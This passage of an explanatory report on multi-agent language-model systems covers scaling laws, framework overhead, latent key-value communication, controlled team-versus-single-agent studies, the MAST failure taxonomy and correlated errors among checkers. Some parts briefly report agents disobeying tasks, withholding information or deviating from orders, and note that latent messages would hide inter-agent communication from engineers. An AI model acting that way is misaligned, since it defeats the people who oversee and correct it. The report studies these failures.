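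Lost detail is less serious if an agent can recover it. In Codex, OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows for anything the notes left out. A top manager could search the workers' original reports too, as long as something in its 200,000 tokens prompted it to look.

### Waiting, and Amdahl's law

Agents also lose time waiting for each other. Mao and colleagues recorded how four agents spent their time on one programming task. With Claude Code's subagents, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for delegated work, and all the agents together spent 44% of theirs waiting. DeLM's agents, which claimed tasks from a shared queue, waited 2% of the time and finished 5.5 times as fast. That speedup was extreme; across the ten tasks compared, four DeLM agents were about 2.6 times as fast on average.

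Some waiting is unavoidable because one step depends on another. Amdahl's law, from the early days of parallel computing, gives the most that $N$ processors or agents can gain:

$$C(N) = \frac{N}{1 + a(N-1)},$$

where $C(N)$ is the group's speed compared with one agent's, and $a$ is the share of the work that cannot be divided. If renaming the billing function takes up 10% of a job and nothing else can start until it is done, ten agents finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 agents finish it 9.2 times as fast. No number of agents can be more than $1/a$, or ten, times as fast.

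This limit applies to a job of fixed size. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) contrasts it with John Gustafson's more optimistic law, which assumes the job grows with the number of processors. If the rename takes no longer but the work after it grows a hundredfold, 100 agents do about 90 times as much as one agent in the same time. A large organization that takes on more projects can therefore keep more agents busy than one that tries to finish a single project sooner.

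In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents completing 20 small programming tasks. They varied how many tasks depended on earlier ones. As the law predicts, teams gained the most speed when the tasks were largely independent and almost none when most of them formed a chain. On the chained jobs, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average but were only 1.13 times as fast.

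Those results come from teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned in advance. Across all types of job, such teams worked at a median of 1.36 times the speed of one agent. When agents chose their own tasks, the median was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single agent. These agents sent more messages, overwrote each other's files and started tasks before prerequisite tasks were finished. Their teams had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. However, they waited less for slow teammates because faster agents could pick up unfinished work.

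The teams with assigned tasks had an unfair advantage because the researchers had already divided the work for them. An agent that has to divide the work while the others wait can slow a team down. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of ten agents that shared a forum with teams in which one agent assigned the work and collected the reports. On all three tasks, the teams with a manager did worse than the forum teams and worse than the same number of agents working independently. Workers waited for the manager and could share findings only through it.

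### Gunther's law and the size at which groups peak

Under Amdahl's law, an extra agent may be useless but never does harm. Neil Gunther's *universal scalability law* adds a term for the cost of keeping agents consistent:

$$C(N) = \frac{N}{1 + a(N-1) + bN(N-1)}.$$

Here $a$ measures waiting for something that only one agent can use at a time, such as a lock, and $b$ measures the delay from keeping the agents' information consistent. The last term grows with the number of pairs of agents, because each agent may have to exchange updates with every other. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives examples of both. A parallel text search can have $a$ and $b$ equal to zero because its parts don't depend on each other, while work that requires locks has a positive $a$.

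If $b$ is above zero, the group reaches its highest output at

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{b}}$$

and then declines. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, compares this term to Brooks's law, the programmer Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The table uses made-up values, with $a = 0.05$, to show how much a small $b$ matters.

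| Agents | Output with $b = 0$ | Output with $b = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

The two columns hardly differ at ten agents, but at 1,000 the group in the last column gets less done than one agent working alone. A successful trial with a small group is therefore weak evidence of how a large one will perform.

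Lin's Cursor agents, 20 of which did the work of one to three while they shared a locked file, provide a rough estimate of $a$. If they did the work of two and $b$ was zero, then

$$2 = \frac{20}{1 + 19a},$$

so $a$ is about 0.47, and no number of agents would have exceeded the output of about 2.1. If they did the work of three, $a$ would be about 0.30 and the limit about 3.4.

One data point cannot determine two unknowns, however. Setting $a$ to zero and $b$ to about 0.024 fits just as well, and in that case six or seven agents would have done the work of 3.5. Removing two thirds of the agents would therefore reduce output slightly if waiting was the problem but increase it if consistency was. Lin's report that the agents spent most of their time waiting favors the waiting explanation. The estimate describes only agents sharing that lock and can't be used to predict how other groups will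 scale, including Lin's later ones.

Some groups of agents do get worse as they grow. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave teams of up to 100 agents a shared forum, and the team of 100 scored lower than the team of 64 on all four tasks. They ran each team size only one to five times, and the forum's index in these large teams left out older posts that an agent had already read. They also point to members copying each other until the whole team settles on one solution, a cause that is not in Gunther's formula.

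Performance can also peak at much smaller group sizes. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 61% accuracy on algebra questions with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. Context length was the same throughout, so it did not cause the decline. In other cases, a larger group gets more done but less efficiently. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, but a measure of efficiency dropped from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

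### What the software adds

Developers often build groups of agents with a *framework*, ready-made software that passes messages, stores memory and controls which agent runs next. Orogat and colleagues measured how much time a framework adds by asking a small model, GPT-4o mini, "What is 2+2?" The median time was 495 milliseconds when they called the model directly and between 527 and 1,275 milliseconds through six common frameworks. Most of the difference came from the model's response time, since five of the six frameworks spent 21 milliseconds or less on their own work.

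The exception was Concordia, a framework for social simulations, which took 30.6 seconds. A minimal program that the researchers wrote with the same basic design took 522 milliseconds, so the delay came from Concordia's implementation.

Frameworks can increase token use more than running time. On a simple trip-planning task, a LangGraph version, in which the developer fixed the order of steps, called the model four times and used 183 tokens. A CrewAI version, in which agents delegated to one another, made seven calls and used 3,140 tokens. CrewAI's planning step, which requests a plan before each answer, made Claude Opus 5 take 9 to 15 times as long on short math and general-knowledge questions without improving its accuracy.

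### Passing internal states instead of text

All these costs apply to agents that communicate in text, which conveys only a small part of what a model has computed. For each token it processes, Llama 3 70B stores keys and values that together contain about 164,000 numbers, which it uses when processing later tokens. An agent receiving a handoff gets only words and has to compute its own numbers from them. In *latent communication*, agents send each other some of these numbers directly.

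Systems differ in what they send. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) explains that CIPHER sends a weighted average of the vectors for possible next tokens, so the sender doesn't have to choose just one. Others send vectors from inside the network, and several recent systems send the keys and values the sender has stored for every token. In principle, the receiver can then continue as if it had processed the sender's context itself, according to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey. In the method *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes, the software joins the sender's keys and values to those of the receiver's system prompt, renumbers the positions to form one sequence, and lets the receiver generate text from there.

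Reusing stored keys and values can save computing time even where ordinary prompt caching doesn't work. *KVCOMM* (2025) describes a way to reuse them after different openings by estimating how much each opening changes them. With three agents on one chip, the method processed prompts about 6.7 times faster.

It is less clear that latent communication makes agents more accurate. LatentMAS, one of the best-known systems, reportedly gains an average of 2.8% over text communication across nine benchmarks. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether such gains come from what the sender passes on. They gave one agent a list of made-up facts and asked another agent a multiple-choice question about them. The results showed that the channel can carry facts. With the sender's keys and values, a Qwen3-8B receiver answered every question correctly. When the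 sender had read an irrelevant list, the receiver was right 23–25% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

On standard math and science questions, which the receiver could attempt alone, Cheng and colleagues replaced the sender's keys and values with those from a different question. With the Qwen3 models, this changed accuracy by less than their preset margin of 2.8 points. On medical questions, the swap lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while replacing all the numbers with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The receiver evidently needed some well-formed input but made little use of the sender's work on that question. Cheng and colleagues also tested two other systems on made-up facts. One carried part of the information, and they detected no transfer in the other.

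The made-up facts are the more relevant test for coordination, since agents mostly need facts that only other agents have. Plain text works on that test too. With the facts directly in the prompt, Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly, and Mistral Nemo 12B did better with text (nearly 100%) than with the sender's keys and values (84–86%). A wider channel would not have helped the invoice copy either, because the function's new name fits into a few tokens and the difficulty was getting somebody to send it.

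Latent communication also does little to relieve a manager's reading limit. The keys and values for a 2,000-token report still take up 2,000 positions in the receiver's context, and those for the 80,000 tokens of work behind it would take up 80,000. With Llama 3 70B, the short report's keys and values come to over 300 million numbers. Researchers are working on compression, and *KVMARK* (2026) mentions a method that keeps only 10–20% of the positions.

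Most of these methods require the sender and receiver to be copies of the same model, or at least closely compatible models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a way to combine keys and values from models of different sizes, but both models must first process the same prompt. A group of identical instances easily meets the compatibility requirement, provided its operator has access to the models' internal numbers.

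The greater drawback for such a group is that people can't read the messages. An engineer investigating a failed merge could no longer see what one agent had told another, and Git could not show which part of a message had changed. Correcting a stale fact would also be harder, because a harness can replace `total_due` in a printout but has no simple way to find it among millions of numbers. Tampering would be hard to notice for the same reason, so *KVMARK* proposes a hidden watermark that breaks if anyone alters the numbers in transit.

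## Controlled comparisons of agent teams with a single agent

A team usually has more computing power than a single agent, so researchers can tell whether coordination raised its score only if they give both the same resources. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published by Kim and colleagues from Google and MIT in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, compares the two this way across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180.

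### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four types of team. In an *independent* team, three agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds. In a *decentralized* team, three agents debated for three rounds. A *hybrid* team had an orchestrator, but its workers could also exchange some messages directly.

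The researchers tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four benchmarks. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They later added two benchmarks, on which they tested only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every structure had the same prompts, tools and total amount of reasoning, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. Three agents sharing this total equally would have had 1,600 tokens each.

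The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change with the best and worst type of team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
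| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

In absolute terms, the largest gain was from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the largest loss was from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average across all benchmarks and team types, using a team lowered the success rate by 0.3%.

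Judging from the logs, the results seem to have differed so much because Finance-Agent tasks were easier to divide usefully than PlanCraft tasks. In Finance-Agent, one worker could study regulation and news, another a company's official filings, and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A typical PlanCraft task takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up part of the token budget.

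The budgets may have been equal only in reasoning tokens. Centralized teams and single agents had similar overall success rates (46.3% and 46.6%), but by Kim and colleagues' measure, single agents achieved about three times as much success per token. The teams therefore seem to have used about three times as many tokens in total.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success rate on the same benchmark, and several measures of coordination. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

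$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate on a standardized scale. The effect is zero at $P \approx 0.17$, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, additional agents should help, and above it they should do harm. The exact figure is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

To measure how well the formula predicts, the researchers used *cross-validation*. They divided the 260 results into five parts, fitted the formula to four of them, predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each part. They then calculated

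$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is an actual success rate, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average. Perfect predictions would give 1, and guessing the average every time would give 0. The formula's $R^2$ was 0.373, so its squared errors were 37.3% smaller than those from guessing the average. This is useful, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A much simpler formula, with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little.

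The formula was better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It identified the best structure for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, compared with 54% for predictions based on ability alone. It was less accurate for newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best on BrowseComp-Plus, but a centralized or decentralized team did better with all three models.

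Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Caution is warranted partly because there were only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark are not independent. When the researchers corrected for this, the term behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$). A single agent's success rate still predicted success in general, but perhaps only because tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

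The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where a single agent scored 65% and the best team 70%. Each test had only 20 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so chance alone could produce part of the pattern. The gain from a team is its score minus the single agent's, so when chance raises or lowers the single agent's score, it shifts the measured gain in the opposite direction. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, avoided this problem in their own test of the rule by measuring each model's ability on other tasks.

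### What 17-fold error amplification means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams amplified them 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often.

The study has two definitions of error amplification. The task-level version compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

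$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}.$$

Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630/0.534, or about 1.2. Kim and colleagues estimate this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 across the structures.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level version, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in agents' logs. They define it as the extra work caused by coordination failures. This definition is hard to apply to independent teams, which have no coordination to fail. Kim and colleagues described it more clearly in January 2026 as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Agents in an independent team don't check each other's answers, whereas an orchestrator can catch some mistakes before it combines the results. Decentralized teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams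 5.1.

Omission rates in the study also suggest that central checking helps. Centralized teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 15.8–25.2% for single agents. But the trace-level score did not significantly predict success by itself once the formula included the other measures. It was associated with lower success mainly where single agents did well. The ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is therefore a poor guide to how much more reliable a centralized team will be.

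### MAST: fourteen ways for a team to fail

Success rates don't show why teams fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere classified failures in 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed, depending on the framework. The models were from the GPT-4 series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all far behind current ones. The researchers' list, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three categories. The percentages below are shares of all the failures they identified.

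| Category | Types of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32% |
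| Checking | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

The 32% figure for misalignment between agents probably overstates how many failures come from working in a team. Its largest item is acting against one's own reasoning, which an agent working alone can also do. Without that item, the share is 19%. Ignoring or withholding information accounts for less than 3%. But some failures in the first category may come from poor coordination, such as repeating a step because no agent recorded that it was done.

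Better checking is a promising remedy. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports a 15.6% improvement from adding a check of the overall objective. Meiklejohn considers failures between agents the hardest to fix, because agents don't model what the others need to know and better prompts don't solve this.

Later studies suggest that checking also matters with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to agents diagnosing problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. The gap was also large with Kimi K2 (83% and 43%) and GPT-OSS-120B (94% and 50%). This doesn't prove that incorrect checking caused the failures, since an agent with a wrong answer has more opportunity to approve something wrong.

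Agents also have difficulty combining the information they share. Meiklejohn describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents sent each other the right information but often failed to work out the answer from it. *ToMAS* (2026) likewise reports that agents can exchange messages successfully and still fail to combine the information in them. Failing to combine facts already in an agent's context is a reasoning problem that more communication would not solve.

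MAST also fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and keep some information private. Three of MAST's failure types, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, depend on a shared process and don't arise in such teams. Other types change meaning. For example, an agent that withholds information may be failing its team while doing what its user wants.

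### Does the threshold hold for newer models?

The models in Kim and colleagues' main study are now old. The study's single agents averaged 52% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on the same benchmark in July 2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), so a team could improve on its score by at most three points. But users tend to give better models harder tasks, and a single agent's success rate on those tasks may stay well below 97%.

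Yang and Shi tested the threshold on agents that serve customers of a simulated airline, shop or phone company. In about 7,950 conversations with six models, they compared one agent with a team made up of an orchestrator, an agent with access to the database and an adviser on company policy. They limited the tokens the team could write, based on what the single agent had used. In their main analysis, the team's success rate was 28 points lower on average. According to the threshold, a team should have helped in two of the combinations, but it did worse in both, by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

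This is evidence that a low single-agent score isn't enough to make a team worthwhile, though a design flaw weakens it. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing descriptions of the tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of its orders to change data. The models were also fairly small, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. With a different model playing the customer, the team gained 10 points in one combination near the threshold.

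Results from DeLM, the system with a task queue and a shared log, contradict the threshold in the opposite direction. In small tests, single agents succeeded far more than 45% of the time, yet pairs of DeLM agents did better in all four comparisons. DeLM's agents had far more time and many more tokens than the teams in the Google study, which may have contributed to the different result.

Pairs don't always benefit, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they had to share work. Any threshold probably depends on how well the team coordinates as well as how good one agent is.

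### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The researchers concluded that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

That limit depends on the small budget. Wang and colleagues, whose agents shared a forum, let each agent work for 12 hours. They used the model Qwen3.8-27B on 12 tasks, from speeding up programs for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. A scoring program kept the best result. On eight of the tasks, one team of ten scored higher on average than the best of ten agents working alone. In classifying the nodes of a network, the team scored 79.0 and the best lone agent 69.1. Both groups had ten agents working for the same time, so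 the difference most likely came from sharing information.

The researchers then asked how best to organize 100 agents. If $B$ agents form teams of size $k$, the expected best score is roughly

$$V_k(B) \approx \mu_k + \sigma_k \sqrt{2 \ln (B/k)},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average score of such a team and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of its scores. A hundred separate agents provide many chances of a lucky result, but each has a low average. A single team of 100 has only one chance. Ten teams of ten combine a higher average with several chances, and they beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped less on tasks the model found easy, which fits the general idea behind the threshold.

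Other studies report gains in even larger groups. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, in which scores on 24-hour tasks rose as teams grew from one agent to 100, though each additional agent contributed less. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), the ScaleMAS system improved on one task every time the researchers doubled the number of agents, reaching 50.9% with 128. DeLM never exceeded 7% on that task. The researchers attribute the decline of other large teams to the lack of a limit on how many messages agents must read. ScaleMAS agents instead cite the messages they build on, which helps identify the important ones. The result comes from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a single task.

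Adding agents to a team can help little if they all make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. One of the method's two parameters indicates whether that number keeps rising as the team grows or reaches a ceiling. The trial could keep an engineer from paying for 100 agents that provide only as much independent evidence as a few.

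### Whether equal budgets are the right test

There is a theoretical argument that a single agent should win if both sides have equal budgets. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. Then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M),$$

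where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarizing $C$ can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that has $C$ could always write the same messages itself and reason from them, so an ideal single agent can't do worse than the team.

The argument makes two important assumptions. The first is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team working step by step did better than a single agent. The second is that everything the team knows comes from $C$. The second assumption fails if ten workers read ten long documents and the single agent has room or time for only one.

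In their main experiments, Tran and Kiela used questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best of five team designs averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. These results support using one agent for a self-contained question, but such questions hardly test the advantages of a team.

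Researchers also disagree about what should be equal. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading the same instructions several times, which prompt caching makes cheap, so they matched the tokens each system wrote. Tran and Kiela matched reasoning tokens, and Wang and colleagues matched agents and hours. Cost may be the fairest measure for somebody paying the bill. When Wang and colleagues compared costs, teams running the small Qwen model beat five single agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

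If the aim is speed, comparing a team with a single agent on an equal token budget leaves out the team's main benefit. At 100 tokens per second, ten agents can write up to 3.6 million tokens in an hour, while a single agent would need ten hours to write as many. A user who needs a result within the hour needs to know which arrangement produces the best result by then, and whether the improvement is worth the price. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that teams may use more computing to finish sooner, but they did not test this.

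More time may not help a single agent much either. In Wang and colleagues' network task, extending an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing a forum for 6 hours, which is also 12 agent-hours, scored 5.4 points higher than one agent did in 6 hours. Giving the single agent more time is fair, but the comparison has to include the point at which extra time stops helping.

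We can also learn little about tasks too large for one context from Kim and colleagues' experiments, which had a budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. A fair test on such tasks would compare a team with a single agent that uses compaction or works through the parts one at a time, with a fresh context for each. As a single agent, Kimi K2.5 scored close to its own swarm on BrowseComp when its harness cleared old history. A task that overflows a context window therefore doesn't always need a team, though a single agent still has to do everything in sequence.

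Nobody has compared agent teams with a single agent on the largest jobs. *Avalon-M1* notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but did not attempt a run with a single agent. A single agent would need about 27 years to work as many hours as 10,000 agents work in one day.

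## How shared context spreads errors and false agreement

The forum that helped Wang and colleagues' agents build on each other's discoveries could have spread a false claim just as easily. Suppose one billing copy misreads the code and posts a note that `balance_due` returns an amount before tax. The invoice and report copies read the note and both add tax to the amount. A fourth agent that checks the note then finds two parts of the program that agree with it and concludes that it is correct, even though both parts are based on the same misreading.

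Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating. If the code doesn't specify whether amounts are in dollars or cents, three copies of one model may all guess dollars. Removing the shared notes would prevent the tax error but not the dollar error. An engineer can tell the two causes apart by having agents answer separately before they read each other's work. Mistakes they share at that stage come from their weights or common instructions, and mistakes that appear only later probably come from what they read.

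### Why ten checkers can be worth two

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error copies share before they communicate. They had 15 small and medium-sized models estimate quantities in 529 questions, about 350 times per question. Each model's answers scattered independently, but often around a value far from the truth, and averaging removes only the scatter. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the right value, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

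A short calculation shows how much correlation matters. Suppose $n$ checkers each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr).$$

With independent checkers, $r$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent checkers:

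$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. At that correlation, ten checkers are equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 across questions, so ten copies of one model are equivalent to only 1.1 independent checkers.

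Kohli had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

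The same problem affects code review. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term *false agreement* for cases where two checkers both accept a false claim. If the checkers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of faulty changes. If their errors are independent, 1% of faulty changes get past both, but with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, 9.1% do. The second reviewer then catches only about one in eleven of the faulty changes the first missed.

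Models often make the same mistake, too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models, those that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Better models make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

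### How agents copy errors from each other

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a false claim spreads through reuse. An agent with the claim in its context produces work that relies on it, and that work enters other agents' contexts. The group fails when the claim becomes a stable consensus.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the original error, which occurred a median of five steps before the visible failure. In the most common pattern, an agent formed a wrong belief about the state of the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In 90% of the runs with one system, Magentic-One, the agents had evidence against the error but didn't use it.

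Agents seem particularly ready to copy wording. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that left notes for each other on a public wiki. The agents kept no memory from one run to the next, so later ones could learn from earlier ones only through the pages. The researchers tracked 17 conventions with two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. The probability that an agent used form A was roughly

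$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,s,$$

where $s$ is form A's share of the uses already on the page. The constant $\mu_A$ is the probability of writing A on a page that contains only B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse. For names that agents had invented on the wiki, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ together averaged 0.09. Once the first writer had used such a name, the next agent would therefore repeat it more than 90% of the time.

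This gave the agents a common vocabulary without any planning, but it also let the first writer determine what the others wrote. De Marzo and colleagues worry that procedures and claims about right answers could take hold in the same way. Their data are limited to page choices, usernames and wording, and agents may be more careful with claims they can check. But an agent that finds the tax note on an otherwise empty page has little reason to doubt it.

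### Private facts and unreliable sources

A group can also reach the wrong conclusion even when every statement its agents make is true. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone has favor a wrong option and the right one becomes clear only when members combine their private facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. West City lies across a bridge and has supplies, East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Every agent knows this much. Each also has one private fact:

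- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. No agent can work this out from its own fact alone.

Across 15 models and 65 tasks in which the agents in a group held different facts, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a private fact once another agent had mentioned it, but they didn't try to find out what the others knew. Nobody had told them that their information differed.

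Larger groups did worse, perhaps partly because a shared fact is more likely to come up when more agents can mention it. If each agent mentions any given fact it has with probability 0.3, a private fact comes up 30% of the time. A fact that every agent has comes up $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, of the time with four agents and 97% of the time with ten. More of the discussion therefore goes to what everyone already knew. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many experiments in which human groups also spent much more of their discussions on common information than on private information.

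Anthropic ran a hidden-profile test in August 2026 in which groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted for one. Over 400 episodes per model, most members of the Mythos 5 groups voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running other models managed this only 17–36% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

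A group could succeed only if an agent recognized that its private fact was decisive and argued for it, and the others gave that fact more weight than the apparent consensus. So the groups would probably have done better if their members had trusted each other more.

In another of Anthropic's August experiments, more trust would have made things worse. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlapped, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could work out which scout was lying because the false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

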